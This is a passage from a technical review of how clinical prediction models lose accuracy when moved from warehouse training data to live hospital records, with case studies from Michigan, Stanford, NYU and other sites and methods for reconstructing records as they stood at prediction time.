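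These fields can also change within one stay. The record may contain last year's weight until a nurse weighs the patient, or an old address until a clerk updates it. Ötles and colleagues found that even the patient's county could differ between the live and warehouse data for this reason. Still, the effect on Michigan's infection score was tiny. Replacing the live values with the warehouse versions raised the AUROC by 0.001 for body mass index and by 0.001 for county and state. For age, gender, race, marital status and type of insurance, the AUROC did not change to three decimal places. Only 124 of the model's 8,070 inputs were demographic, so a score that relied heavily on neighborhood or body mass index could be more sensitive to these differences.

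Databases define sex and gender fields differently. OMOP's field is meant for sex at birth, and HL7's guide warns against using it to study gender identity. If the live feed instead reads a field for legal sex or gender identity, the input may differ from the training data for transgender patients. OHDSI's rules for the insurance data also remove anyone with two different values for sex, whether because of a typing error or a real change. Training data drawn from the converted records would include no such people, but a live system would presumably score them.

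### How often demographic fields change

Knighton (2018), in *Is a Patient's Current Address of Record a Reasonable Measure*, found that the recorded address changed over 14 months for 27.2% of 490,228 patients of a health system in Utah. Changes were more common in the most deprived neighborhoods (36.6%) than in the least deprived (22.9%), among Black patients (39.4%) than White patients (26.7%), and among patients aged 18 to 30 (41.7%) than those aged 70 or over (16.0%). Some of these changes may have been minor corrections. All the patients had visited at least twice, which gave staff a chance to update the address. *Novel use of three administrative datasets to establish a cohort* reports that addresses in New Zealand's national patient index were least accurate for people who moved often and had little contact with the health system.

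An outdated address does not always change a model's input much. Many scores use the address only to estimate neighborhood deprivation, and 78% of the Utah patients who moved went to an area in the same or a neighboring fifth of the deprivation scale. Knighton concluded that an address remains good enough for this estimate for one to three years. But the definition of "neighboring" was generous, because it included two-step moves for people who started at either end of the scale. Only 42% stayed in exactly the same fifth. The similarity in deprivation between old and new addresses would also help less in a model that uses the county or the distance to the hospital.

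Insurance can change even more often in some groups. *Effectiveness of an insurance enrollment support tool on insurance rates* reports on patients at community health centers in Oregon who received help enrolling. Of the 1,498 who were uninsured at the time, 50.3% had Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes, within 12 months. Patients who seek such help are not typical of the uninsured, but an extract that keeps only the latest value would show about half of this group as having had Medicaid all along.

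*Consistency, completeness and external validity of ethnicity recording in NHS primary care* (Andrews, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) used the records of 25 million patients in England. General practices had recorded an ethnicity for 78.2% of them, and adding hospital data raised this to 92.5%. The practices keep every entry with its date, so the researchers could count the patients who had an entry that differed from their latest one.

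| Latest recorded ethnicity | Patients with a different entry as well |
|---|---|
| White | 1.1% |
| Asian | 6.4% |
| Black | 14.6% |
| Other | 22.4% |
| Mixed | 32.2% |
| All patients | 3.1% |

The overall figure of 3.1% is low mainly because 84% of the patients with a recorded ethnicity were White. A database that kept only the latest entry would hide nearly all of this variation. Andrews and colleagues found that where general practice and hospital records both had an entry, the two matched for 96.9% of White patients but only 34.8% of those recorded as Mixed.

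*Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information* (Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues, 2026) linked the primary care records of 5.86 million US patients to their census answers. Race and ethnicity were missing from the medical records of 19.3% of patients, and another 8.0% had a recorded race or ethnicity that differed from the census. The fields were missing for 17.7% of patients identified in the census as White, 35.2% of those identified as Asian and 39.1% of those identified as Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander. These records were built up over years, so the fields may well be empty more often at a patient's first visit.

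The choices on the form seem to cause many of these differences. About 125,000 patients had a single race in the medical record but were multiracial in the census, and 86% of them came from large practices that had recorded no multiracial patients. The census is also an imperfect standard, since 7.2% of people who had answered more than one census had given inconsistent answers.

Smaller studies that asked patients directly also found frequent errors. According to *Assessing the accuracy of electronic health record gender identity and REaL data*, the recorded race differed from the patient's own answer for 13% of 117 people surveyed at an academic medical center. *Gaps in the Identification of Child Race and Ethnicity* found that the record had the wrong race or ethnicity for 56 of 206 children in an emergency department, including all 17 whose parents described them as multiracial. Such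 an error causes skew only if somebody corrects it between the prediction and the extract.

### What this does to accuracy checks by group

Developers often check whether a model works equally well for different groups of patients, but errors in the recorded group can hide a difference. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* cites a comparison in which medical records correctly identified 70.9% of Black patients as Black and 98.8% of other patients as not Black.

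Suppose 10,000 patients develop an infection, of whom 1,000 are Black, and the model had flagged 60% of the Black patients but 80% of the others. With the error rates above, the record lists 817 patients as Black: 709 who are and 108 who are not. The check would then give these results:

recorded as Black: (709 × 0.60 + 108 × 0.80) / 817 = 62.6%

recorded as not Black: (291 × 0.60 + 8,892 × 0.80) / 9,183 = 79.4%

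The measured gap is about 17 percentage points instead of 20. This assumes that patients with a wrong entry resemble the rest of their group, which may not be true. In the census comparison, 13.7% of patients whose medical records listed them as Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander had type 2 diabetes, but the rate was over 20% among those whose census responses agreed. When Ouyang and colleagues replaced the medical record's categories with those from the census, the gap in diabetes rates between this group and White patients grew from 1.4 to 5.5 percentage points. They measured disease rates, not model accuracy, but a model's alarms and errors would be sorted into the same wrong groups.

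Missing entries can do more damage than wrong ones if they are most common among patients with little history at the hospital. Suppose 1,000 Asian patients develop an infection, and the race field is empty for 350 of them when the score runs, close to the share in the census comparison. The other 650 have visited before, so the model has their medical histories and flags 80% of them. It flags only half of the 350 new patients. A check that uses the race field as it was when the score ran covers only the 650 and gives a detection rate of 80%, but the rate for all 1,000 patients is 69.5%.

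If staff fill in the missing entries later, a check on the extract will include all 1,000 patients. The new patients' medical histories may also be more complete by then, so the model could flag more of them in the extract than it did on the ward. A change in the model's accuracy for a group between the two checks may therefore come from different inputs, different people in the group, or both.

The same field may need one value as a model input and another for sorting patients into groups. An input has to match what the live system could read when the score ran. The grouping only sorts the results afterwards, so an analyst can use a later correction, ideally one based on the patient's own answer. If the analyst applies the same final grouping to the original live scores and to those from the extract, each group will contain the same people both times, and any remaining difference will come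 from the scores.

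## How much accuracy is lost in live use

The accuracy lost to skew is hard to measure because a live model nearly always scores different patients from those in its earlier tests. Ötles and colleagues avoided this problem at Michigan by also scoring the live year's patients with data from the warehouse. Most other studies only compare live accuracy with accuracy on older patients, so their figures combine the effects of skew with those of changes in patients and care.

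### Splitting the gap at Michigan

The Michigan team applied the same infection model, with the same weights, to three datasets. Each year runs from July 10 to June 30.

| Dataset | Route | Hospital stays | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | Warehouse | 25,341 | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21, re-extracted | Warehouse | 26,864 | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21, live | Near-real-time | 26,864 | 0.767 | 0.189 |

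With only the first and last rows, the team would have known that the AUROC had fallen by 0.011 but not why. The middle row has the same route as the first and the same patients as the last. Adding and subtracting its accuracy, A(re-extracted), splits the gap into two parts:

A(earlier) − A(live) = [A(earlier) − A(re-extracted)] + [A(re-extracted) − A(live)]

The first bracket is the time part, which the team attributes to temporal shift. The second is the infrastructure part. For the AUROC, this gives:

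(0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767) = −0.005 + 0.016 = 0.011

The time part is negative because the model's AUROC was slightly higher for the later year's patients when both years' data came from the warehouse. The team suspects that stricter precautions during the pandemic prevented some infections that patients would have caught in the hospital. A larger share of the remaining cases would then have been infections that patients brought with them, which are easier to predict.

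A lower Brier score is better, so the subtractions go the other way:

(0.186 − 0.163) + (0.189 − 0.186) = 0.023 + 0.003 = 0.026

Here the time part makes up almost nine tenths of the gap. (The team reports a total of 0.025, calculated before rounding.) So the change of route mainly affected how patients were ranked, and the change of year mainly affected the size of their scores.

The Brier result is weak evidence about models whose scores are meant as probabilities. About 0.7% of the live patients developed the infection, so giving everyone a risk of 0.7% would have produced a Brier score of about 0.007. The model's Brier score was 27 times that. With so few infections, it is roughly the average squared score of the uninfected patients. Its square root approximates a typical patient's highest score, which rose from about 0.40 in the earlier year to 0.43 in the later one. The ranking of patients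 can stay the same when scores rise this way, as it did when the five invented patients' scores were halved.

Higher scores matter when the alarm threshold is fixed. The positive predictive value fell from 3.6% in the earlier year to 2.6% live, so staff would have received about 38 alarms for each correct one instead of 28. The study gives no positive predictive value for the re-extracted data, so it is unclear how much of this decline came from skew.

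### Which scores and inputs differed

The team also compared the two routes patient by patient, using the highest score from each stay. The live and re-extracted scores had a correlation of 0.9. In 46 stays, or 0.2%, the two scores differed by more than 0.5.

The inputs differed more often than this might suggest. Of the 8,070 yes-or-no questions, 6,178 (77%) had a different answer on at least one patient-day. Every patient stayed for at least three days, so there were more than 80,000 patient-days, and a difference on any one of them was enough for a question to count. Only 1,612 questions (20%) differed on more than 1% of patient-days.

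These counts also depend on how the model represents numbers. It divides the range of each laboratory value into fifths and has a yes-or-no input for each fifth. A small correction that moves a value across a boundary into the next fifth therefore changes two inputs, while a larger correction within one fifth changes none.

The live data form a table with a row for each patient-day and a column for each question. To find out which differences mattered, the team replaced the columns for one group of inputs at a time, such as vital signs, with the same columns from the re-extracted data and recalculated the AUROC. Because the calculations were slow, the team ran this analysis only once, halfway through the study, with data from July 10 to December 21. The live AUROC for that period was 0.769.

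| Inputs replaced with the warehouse version | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medications from earlier visits | +0.018 |
| Current medications | +0.005 |
| Ward locations | +0.003 |
| Length of earlier stays | +0.001 |
| Colonization pressure | +0.001 |
| Body mass index | +0.001 |
| County and state | +0.001 |
| Laboratory results | −0.001 |
| Diagnoses from earlier visits | −0.002 |
| Vital signs | −0.003 |

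The groups not listed made no difference to three decimal places.

Medication history has more than three times the effect of current medications, although each group has 2,731 inputs. Past prescriptions may not have reached the warehouse by the next visit, as with the patient who returned within the week.

The smaller effects are less reliable. Replacing the live vital signs with the more complete warehouse version made the model slightly worse, which may be real but could easily be chance. If chance can lower the AUROC by 0.003, it can also raise it by 0.003, so the result for ward locations does not prove much. The study reports no confidence intervals for the swaps.

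The effects of separate swaps may not add up to the whole gap either. Suppose an infected patient's weights sum to 1.0 in the live data and an uninfected patient's sum to 2.5. The infected patient's live record is missing a past antibiotic and a current one, each worth 1.0. Restoring either drug alone raises the infected patient's sum to 2.0, still below 2.5. Restoring both raises it to 3.0 and corrects the ranking. Swapping each input separately would therefore show no effect, even though the two missing inputs together cause the whole error.

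A swap also creates a record that never existed, with some fields as they stood on the day and others as they stood months later. It cannot show why a group of inputs differs. The 0.018 for medication history could come from late entries, the way the live program joined its two sources, or changes to the class codes that identify earlier inpatient stays.

### Chance, outages and hindsight

The infrastructure gap of 0.016 was not statistically significant. Only 188 of the live patients developed the infection, so each accounts for about 0.005 of the AUROC. Three infected patients dropping from the top of the ranking to the bottom would have been enough to produce the gap.

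However, the test was probably too strict. To calculate confidence intervals for the gaps, the team randomly sampled the live and re-extracted data independently, as if they described different patients. Both datasets describe the same patients, so a set of patients whose outcomes were unusually hard to predict would lower both AUROCs and have little effect on the difference between them.

The published intervals for the two AUROCs allow a rough estimate of how correlation between them affects the uncertainty in the infrastructure gap. If the AUROCs are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the gap is about −0.028 to 0.060. A sample-to-sample correlation of 0.9 would narrow it to about 0.002 to 0.030, which excludes zero, but with a correlation of 0.8 it would still include zero, at about −0.004 to 0.036. The evidence for a gap is therefore stronger than it appears from the study's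 own test, but still borderline.

Even if the gap is real, it is no larger than an ordinary difference between years. The model's AUROC on warehouse data from 2018–19 was 0.794, which is 0.016 higher than in 2019–20. (The comparison slightly flatters the earlier year, because the team had used data from 2018 to decide which rare inputs to drop.)

System failures may also have contributed. The live system failed to run on 10 of 356 days, and a fault in the feed of admissions and transfers delayed some data between mid-December and February. Of the 46 stays with extreme differences between the two scores, 41 included many days without a live run, nearly always more than seven. If the system is down when a patient's risk peaks, the highest live score will be too low even if every input is correct on the other days. The hospital still loses accuracy, but this is not skew as defined here, because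 there is no live input to compare. Long stays give patients more time to catch the infection, so a few of the 41 patients may well have been among the 188 who caught it.

The swaps are some evidence that outages do not explain the whole gap. The swap data ended on December 21, before most of the problems with the feed, and medication history already made a difference of 0.018.

A harder problem is that the re-extracted data contain information that no live system could have had, such as doses that nurses charted after the score had run. The infrastructure gap compares the live system with this impossible standard. A fourth dataset, the as-of view, would split it further:

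A(re-extracted) − A(live) = [A(re-extracted) − A(as-of)] + [A(as-of) − A(live)]

The first bracket would measure the benefit of hindsight, and the second would measure the loss that better software could recover. If the AUROC on the as-of view had been 0.775, for example, each part would have been 0.008. Michigan could not calculate this split because its databases overwrite old values. The largest swap suggests that a good part of the gap was recoverable, since most of a patient's earlier prescriptions were already somewhere in the hospital's systems when the score ran. Current medications are more likely to reflect hindsight.

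The measured gap could also be smaller than the true gap, because the team was still using recent records in July 2021 and later edits might have moved the re-extracted data further from the live version. The team expected little change, though, since most edits come soon after discharge.

### Thirteen models at Stanford

Corbin and colleagues found larger losses at Stanford. They built twelve models that predict, when a doctor orders a blood test, whether the result will be abnormal. Reliably predicting a normal result could spare the patient an unnecessary test. The models used demographics, diagnoses on the problem list, medication orders and earlier laboratory results.

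The team drew 2,000 past orders of each kind per year from 2015 to 2021 to train and test the models. It then ran the models silently on live orders from January 11 to February 15, 2023.

| Result predicted | AUROC, past orders | AUROC, live orders | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium | 0.79 | 0.71 | −0.08 |
| White blood cells | 0.76 | 0.69 | −0.07 |
| Carbon dioxide | 0.69 | 0.62 | −0.07 |
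| Potassium | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.07 |
| Hemoglobin | 0.88 | 0.83 | −0.05 |
| Blood urea nitrogen | 0.85 | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Magnesium | 0.70 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| Hematocrit | 0.86 | 0.83 | −0.03 |
| Albumin | 0.88 | 0.85 | −0.03 |
| Creatinine | 0.78 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| Platelets | 0.79 | 0.77 | −0.02 |
| Calcium | 0.80 | 0.79 | −0.01 |

All twelve models had a lower AUROC in live use, by 0.047 on average. Since guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, the potassium model lost about 40% of its advantage over guessing. The confidence intervals of the two AUROCs did not overlap for six of the models, including those for sodium and hemoglobin. The twelve declines are not independent evidence, because the models shared the same live feed and the same kinds of input, so one wrong mapping of drug names could have harmed them all.

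The team names three possible causes: drift, data that appear in the warehouse to be available at prediction time but are not, and imperfect mapping between the two databases. The last two are skew. Some drift certainly occurred, since the average past order was placed about five years before the live ones. The share of abnormal sodium results rose from 12% to 17%, and the patients with magnesium orders were on average nine years older in the live trial. A later warehouse extract of the same five weeks would have separated drift from skew, as it did at Michigan, but the study does not include one.

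The genetic-test model that Kim and colleagues ran on the same system was about as accurate live (AUROC 0.77) as on past orders (0.76), even though its inputs had changed. Visible differences in the inputs therefore need not harm a model much. This model's most important inputs included the patient's age, earlier blood diseases and blood counts. Age does not depend on how quickly staff enter data, and a long-standing diagnosis may have been in the record for years.

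But with so few live cases, the study could easily have missed a loss as large as the sodium model's. The team chose the sample size to distinguish an AUROC of 0.80 from 0.60 when comparing the model with physicians. The live orders also came from only three hematologists, whose patients may have been easier or harder to predict than those in the training data. The two Stanford studies are therefore compatible, even though their headline results look different.

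### A COVID-19 model in New York

A model can also appear to lose accuracy by one measure and gain it by another. *A validated, real-time prediction model for favorable outcomes in hospitalized COVID-19 patients* (Razavian, Major and colleagues, 2020) describes a model at NYU Langone Health that was meant to help doctors decide who could safely go home. The model predicts whether a patient will go the next 96 hours without an adverse event, such as death, intensive care or a need for high levels of oxygen.

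| | Past patients | Live patients |
|---|---|---|
| Period of admission or scoring | March 3 – April 26, 2020 | May 15 – 24, 2020 |
| Patients tested | 664 | 445 |
| Predictions | 5,914 | 109,913 |
| AUROC | 0.951 | 0.868 |
| Average precision | 0.886 | 0.908 |

Average precision summarizes the positive predictive value over all possible thresholds. Unlike the AUROC, it rises when the predicted outcome becomes more common. Suppose a threshold flags 60% of the patients who will do well and 10% of those who won't. If 40 of 100 patients do well, the model flags 24 of them and 6 others, so 80% of its flags are correct. If 60 do well, it flags 36 of them and 4 others, so 90% are correct even though the model has not improved. In New York, the share of patients with an adverse event fell from 51.6% to 44.0%, which probably explains some of the rise in average precision.

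The change in patients may also explain some of the fall in AUROC. High levels of oxygen support count as an adverse event, and patients already receiving it usually still need it the next day, so they are easy to rank below those who will do well. When Razavian and colleagues left out predictions made during such support, the AUROC on past patients was only 0.781. The live test had fewer of these easy cases because the share of patients who needed more than a simple nasal tube fell from 45.6% to 35.1%.

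Suppose the model correctly ranked every comparison with a patient on high oxygen and 78.1% of the others. For a change in the mix of patients alone to lower the AUROC from 0.951 to 0.868, patients on high oxygen would have to fall from 78% to 40% of the unfavorable outcomes. The share of patients who needed the support changed much less than that. But the test is based on predictions rather than patients, and a few people with long stays on a ventilator can contribute a great many predictions. The mix of patients could therefore account for most of the drop, though it is impossible to be sure.

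The timing of the predictions also changed. In the past data, the model made a prediction whenever a blood count arrived, about once a day, so it always had fresh results. The live system made one every 30 minutes, often with results from many hours earlier. It also gave no score when an input was missing, whereas the team had filled most such gaps in the past data. The live AUROC therefore covers only patients with complete inputs and may not reflect the effect of late entries. Clinicians could also see the live scores and may have acted on them.

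Despite this, the model remained useful. Among the live predictions it marked as low risk, 93.3% preceded a favorable outcome, compared with 90% in the past data. That percentage matters more than the AUROC for a tool that helps doctors choose whom to discharge.

### Inputs that are mostly empty

The largest loss of accuracy comes from a health system in Illinois. In *Clinical Analytics Prediction Engine (CAPE)*, Shah, Konchak and colleagues (2020) tested models that predict death in hospital and readmission within 30 days. They used past records from 2012 to 2017, then ran the models live on 11,807 patients in 2018, four hours after arrival and again before discharge.

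| Outcome | AUROC, past records | AUROC, live before discharge | AUROC, live four hours after arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Readmission | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

The models used diagnosis codes marked as present on admission. The past records contained such a code for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in 23.9% of stays, but the live records had one in only 3.1%. For cancer, the figures were 10.7% and 0.6%. The share of patients with atrial fibrillation in their medical history rose from 49.1% to 58.6%, so the patients had not become healthier. Most of the codes had not yet been entered, and the models treated a missing code as the absence of the disease.

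This is clear evidence of skew in the inputs, but it does not account for the whole drop from 0.91 to 0.77. Doctors know less about a patient four hours after arrival than at discharge, so even a model with perfectly matched data would be less accurate at that point. The missing comparison is a test on past records limited to what was available at hour four. The readmission model used fewer codes and lost only 0.02, which supports the idea that the codes mattered. However, readmission is a different outcome, and the model was not very good at predicting it to begin with. Shah and colleagues considered the early accuracy acceptable because a score at discharge comes too late to help.

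In *Deployment and validation of the CLL treatment infection model*, Agius, Riis-Jensen and colleagues (2024) moved a model from a research database to a Danish hospital's Epic system. The model predicts whether a patient newly diagnosed with chronic lymphocytic leukemia will need treatment or have a serious infection within two years. Staff had entered key facts into the research database by hand, but in the hospital's system most of these facts existed only in free text, which the model could not read.

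| Input | Missing in research data | Missing in hospital data |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical stage | 0% | 72% |
| Mutation status of an antibody gene | 21% | 91% |
| Chromosome test | 0% | 99.5% |
| General fitness rating | 0.4% | 100% |

Among patients with high-confidence predictions, the model's positive predictive value was 72% in the research data and 58% in the hospital data. Its sensitivity, the share of actual events it predicted, was about the same, at 75% and 79%. But only a quarter of the hospital's patients had high-confidence predictions, and the model did much worse when the test included the rest.

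The fall in positive predictive value suggests that the missing facts mattered, but the comparison is rough. The hospital patients were diagnosed later and came from two hospitals instead of nine, and the team scored them retrospectively rather than in live use. The research test also included only patients with a complete set of standard risk markers. Among hospital patients whose stage and mutation status were on file, the positive predictive value was 94%, higher than in the research data. But the model made only 31 confident predictions in that group, and about 19 were positive, including one false alarm, so the published confidence interval of 94.1% to 94.4% is far too narrow. Agius and colleagues have started work on having staff enter the two facts in structured form.

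The losses in Illinois and Denmark are consistent with the London bed-demand study, in which Hunter and colleagues found that a model using inputs from half-completed forms lost more accuracy than a simpler model.

Dropping unavailable inputs before launch can also make a model look worse, even if there is no skew in live use. UCLA's first model for death after surgery had 58 inputs and an AUROC of 0.925, while the version that Wingert and colleagues put into use had 32 inputs and an AUROC of about 0.87. They removed the procedure code and case number because neither was available until after the operation, and 24 timestamps because they had little effect on the result. The two versions were also tested on different patients, so the whole difference can't be attributed to going live. The first test included outpatients and a second medical center, while the live system covered only inpatients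 at the larger, higher-acuity center. Outpatients rarely die after surgery, so including them makes it easier to get a high AUROC.

### Smaller losses in Germany and Philadelphia

Some models lose very little accuracy. Sun, Depraetere and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals*, tested models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury in three German hospitals. At discharge, the average AUROC was 0.948 on past data and 0.942 live. Most of the authors work for Dedalus, the company that built the models.

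Such a test is easier at discharge, when the live record is nearly complete, than at the end of the first day. For the end of the first day, the paper reports averages of 0.830 on past data and 0.831 live, but its other averages imply that the first figure should be about 0.840, which would mean a loss of about 0.01. Some models changed by more than the average. For example, one hospital's delirium model fell from 0.853 to 0.809 at the end of the first day, while the sepsis models improved on average.

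The losses may be small partly because Sun and colleagues trained the models on partial records as well as complete ones. They also trained each model on data from the hospital that would use it. When they ran each hospital's live data through the other hospitals' models, the average AUROC at discharge fell by 0.08, far more than the loss from moving to live use.

A more recent trial, which used many more inputs than most, had a similar result. In *P-WIN deployment*, Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026) ran a model silently in the pediatric intensive care unit of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia from January to April 2026. Every 30 minutes, the model used up to 550 inputs to predict emergencies such as cardiac arrests or unplanned breathing tubes.

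| | Past records, 2021–22 | Live, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies predicted 1 to 24 hours ahead | 80% | 73% |
| Admissions with an alert in which it was correct | 11% | 12% |
| Alerts per patient per day | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The live test included only 99 emergencies, and the interval for the 73% runs from 64% to 81%, so the decline could be due to chance. The emergencies the model missed came a median of 25 hours after admission, compared with 151 hours for those it predicted. It caught 80% of emergencies that occurred at least 16 hours after arrival. We would expect this pattern if the live record is thinnest at the start of a stay, but also if early emergencies are harder to predict from any record. Tweedy and colleagues did not run the model on a later extract of the same stays, which could have helped separate these explanations.

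The Philadelphia study also tested whether a simpler model would be safer. A version with only 12 inputs predicted 69% of the emergencies, four percentage points fewer than the full model. So the full model's hundreds of inputs did not put it at a disadvantage, whereas the extra form fields in London did hurt the model there.

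## Building training data as the record stood at prediction time

The extra form fields in London worsened the model's performance because it was trained on completed forms but used on half-empty ones. If the training data had contained the forms as they stood before surgery, the model could have learned how little a blank field means. Such data come from the as-of view, R(t), instead of the finished record, R(S). Few hospitals store the as-of view, so developers have to reconstruct it, start saving it, or approximate it.

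### Filtering on availability time

Suppose a hospital kept every version of every entry, along with the time when the scoring system could first read it. A developer could then build the training data for each patient as follows:

1. List the times at which the live system would have run the score. These must follow the live schedule. Counting back from the outcome, for example to 24 hours before a death, relies on a date that nobody knows in advance.
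2. For each such time, t, take all versions with an availability time at or before t.
3. If several versions of the same entry remain, keep the latest. If the latest is a cancellation, drop the entry.
4. Calculate the model's inputs from what is left.
5. Add the outcome, which can come from the finished record.

Most extracts have only one version of each entry and, at best, an entry time. The table shows how filtering such an extract by entry time affects four entries for one patient, whom the live system scored at noon.

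| Entry | Live record at noon | Later change | In the extract | After filtering for noon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potassium | 3.9 | None | 3.9, entered 08:30 | 3.9 |
| Lactate | No result | Result arrived at 13:10 | 4.1, entered 13:10 | No result |
| Weight | 95 kg | Nurse corrected it at 15:00 | 59 kg, entered 07:00 | 59 kg |
| Creatinine | 1.0 | Laboratory corrected it at 14:00 | 2.0, entered 14:00 | No result |

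The filter works correctly for potassium and lactate. It fails for weight because the correction replaced the value but kept the original entry time, so the training row contains a number that was entered after noon. For creatinine, the correction also replaced the time, so the row is missing a result that was available to the live score. In both cases the correction overwrote the noon value, so no filter can recover it.

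Even when no values are overwritten, the developer has to convert the time each value was entered to the time it became available. *Implementation and prospective performance evaluation of an intraoperative duration prediction model*, a study of a live model that predicts how long an operation will last, found that this delay averaged 3.2 minutes for medications and 2.7 minutes for charted observations, with standard deviations of about a minute. Adding five minutes to every entry time would be a good approximation in that setting.

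*Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network* describes a network whose midnight data extract becomes available at 8:00. An entry made at 23:00 is available after 9 hours, but one made at 01:00 takes 31 hours. Because the delay varies, adding a constant to each entry time would not work. The developer would have to round each entry time up to the next midnight and add eight hours.

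### Recording times for inputs, clinical times for outcomes

Albu and colleagues wrote a tutorial on extracting and preparing hospital data after a project at University Hospitals Leuven, in Belgium, to predict bloodstream infections from central lines. They recommend extracting both the clinically relevant time and the recording time whenever the two differ. For a laboratory test, the clinically relevant time is when staff took the sample, and the recording time is when the result became available. The model's inputs should use the recording time, and outcomes should use the clinically relevant time.

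Suppose a nurse draws blood at 06:00, the score runs at 07:00, and at 08:00 the laboratory reports a creatinine level that meets the definition of acute kidney injury. The 07:00 training row must not contain the result, but the patient already had the injury at 06:00. If the developer dated the outcome to 08:00, a high score at 07:00 would count as a successful prediction of an injury that had already occurred.

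When an entry has no usable recording time, Albu and colleagues suggest placing it at the end of the relevant period. A drug order with only a date would go at the end of that day, and an observation with a default time would go at the end of the nurse's shift. A less cautious option is to assign a typical time, such as noon if doctors place nearly all orders in the morning.

The end-of-day rule protects against leakage but can increase skew. Suppose that of 100 orders, doctors place 90 before noon, 5 between noon and 18:00, and 5 after 18:00. For a score at 18:00, the end-of-day rule excludes all 100 orders from the training data, although the live score would have 95 of them. The noon rule includes all 100, so its only errors are the 5 orders placed after 18:00.

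Patients should also be selected using only data available at the first prediction. For a model that scores patients during their stay, for example, Albu and colleagues warn against excluding those who died. A live system has to score patients before anyone knows who will die.

The start date of an extract can also cause skew. If the data begin in 2014, a patient admitted that year appears to have no medical history, whereas a live score can use years of it. Albu and colleagues therefore prefer to calculate histories in the extraction queries, which can access the hospital's full database, and to run the same queries in live use.

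### Keeping every version

A database can preserve old values by adding a row for each correction instead of overwriting the existing one. Each row then needs two kinds of time: when the value applies to the patient, and when it was in the record. For the patient whose weight a nurse corrected, the table would look like this:

| Weight | Time of measurement | In the record from | In the record until |
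|---|---|---|---|
| 95 kg | 07:00 | 07:00 | 15:00 |
| 59 kg | 07:00 | 15:00 | – |

Suppose a patient weighs 59 kg at 07:00, but the record at noon wrongly gives that weight as 95 kg. A bitemporal table stores both the time each value applies to and the period it was in the record. A query for the record as it stood at noon correctly returns 95 kg, because a model running then would have used that value. A query for the patient's true weight at 07:00 returns 59 kg.

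A research team usually can't change how the hospital's record software stores data, but it can keep past versions of each record in its own copy. The recorded times will then be only as precise as the copying schedule. If the copy runs nightly, a correction made at 15:00 will appear to have been made that night.

An audit log, which tracks who viewed or changed a record, may fill some of the gaps. Before relying on one, a developer should check that it contains the old values. A log might show that a nurse edited a patient's weight at 15:00 but not what the weight was before.

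The simplest method is to save dated snapshots of the tables, but these miss anything that changes between two copies. A midnight snapshot would never contain the 95 kg entry, because staff entered and corrected it on the same day. The safest time to take a snapshot is therefore when the score runs. That is manageable for a daily score, but a hospital that scores patients every 15 minutes would probably have to limit the snapshots to current patients and the fields the model uses.

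Ötles and colleagues call for a way to track "what the database looked like at every moment in time". They point to a system that Netflix described in 2016, which lets engineers calculate a model's inputs from data as they stood on an earlier date. The task is a little harder for a hospital, because it mostly buys its record system from a vendor, whereas Netflix controls the software that produces its data.

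### Saving the inputs from live scoring

A hospital can avoid reconstruction by saving the inputs each time the live system calculates them. Almeida recommends logging them with an identifier for each prediction, mainly so that engineers can compare them with the training data. The log can also serve as training data once the outcomes are known. The logged inputs are g_live(R(t), t) by definition, so they match what the model will receive in use.

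The main cost is time. Michigan trained its infection model on 1,589 infections, but the live system saw only 188 in 356 days. To collect as many from live scoring would take:

1,589 / 188 × 356 days ≈ 3,009 days, or 8.2 years

The original data took only five years to accumulate because those years had more eligible stays and a higher infection rate. After eight years of logging, temporal drift would also affect the oldest rows considerably.

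Storage needs would be small by comparison. The answers to 8,070 yes-or-no questions fit into about one kilobyte, so even 200,000 patient-days a year would need about 200 megabytes.

Logging is much more practical for common outcomes. The London trial recorded 81 admissions to intensive care in three weeks, and at that rate it would reach 1,589 in a little over a year. For rare outcomes, a hospital could still use a small log to adjust a model trained on the extract. An old rule of thumb is to have at least ten events per weight, so 188 infections would support about 19 weights. That is far too few to retrain Michigan's model, but it is enough to correct the overall level and spread of its scores, which requires only two weights.

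A log of inputs is also less flexible than a versioned record. If a developer adds a new input in year three, the log will not contain it for the first two years unless the hospital saved the raw data behind the inputs. The log preserves any faults in the live system too. If the feed sends weights in pounds by mistake, a model trained on two years of those logs will work well until someone corrects the unit, which creates skew between the training data and the live inputs.

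The hospital can start logging inputs before the model is finished by running only the program that calculates them, or it can log them during a silent trial. Starting before clinicians see any scores also helps because the outcomes will not yet reflect their reactions to the model.

### One program for both routes

Using one program for both routes prevents differences in code, such as the two readings of "the past 24 hours" in the potassium example. Almeida recommends a feature store, a shared system that uses a single definition of each input to calculate it for both training and live use.

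For this to work, the program must include every step that changes the data. Albu and colleagues point out that researchers often clean an extract in ways a live system cannot repeat. For example, a temperature sensor on a bladder catheter may slip and read 32°C for an hour. A researcher who can see normal readings before and after will delete the odd ones. A live score calculated during that hour can use only the readings taken so far.

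Albu and colleagues advise correcting such errors only with rules that use past values. In this example, the model could use the highest temperature from the last 24 hours. They advise against correcting individual errors by hand, because the training data would then be more accurate than the data the live model receives. If an error is rare and no rule can fix it, they suggest leaving it in.

A prediction service normally receives one patient's data at a time, so to calculate an input that describes a whole ward, such as bed occupancy, it would need the records of everybody on the ward. Albu and colleagues recommend calculating such inputs in the database query instead, and using the same query for both training and prediction.

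They also propose a test for the code. The developer processes a complete stay in one go, then again in steps, giving the program only the data up to each prediction time. Both runs should produce the same inputs. If the program deletes the 32°C readings because of later ones, the inputs will differ. The test cannot detect the overwritten weight, because both runs read 59 kg from the same extract.

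Shared code also doesn't account for later changes to the record, even if both routes read equivalent tables. In a hospital, a feature store would calculate the patient's dose per kilogram from the wrong weight on the ward and from the corrected weight in training. Almeida's claim that feature stores remove the need to worry about skew may be nearly true at a bank that never rewrites a customer's past transactions.

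### Dropping or replacing unstable inputs

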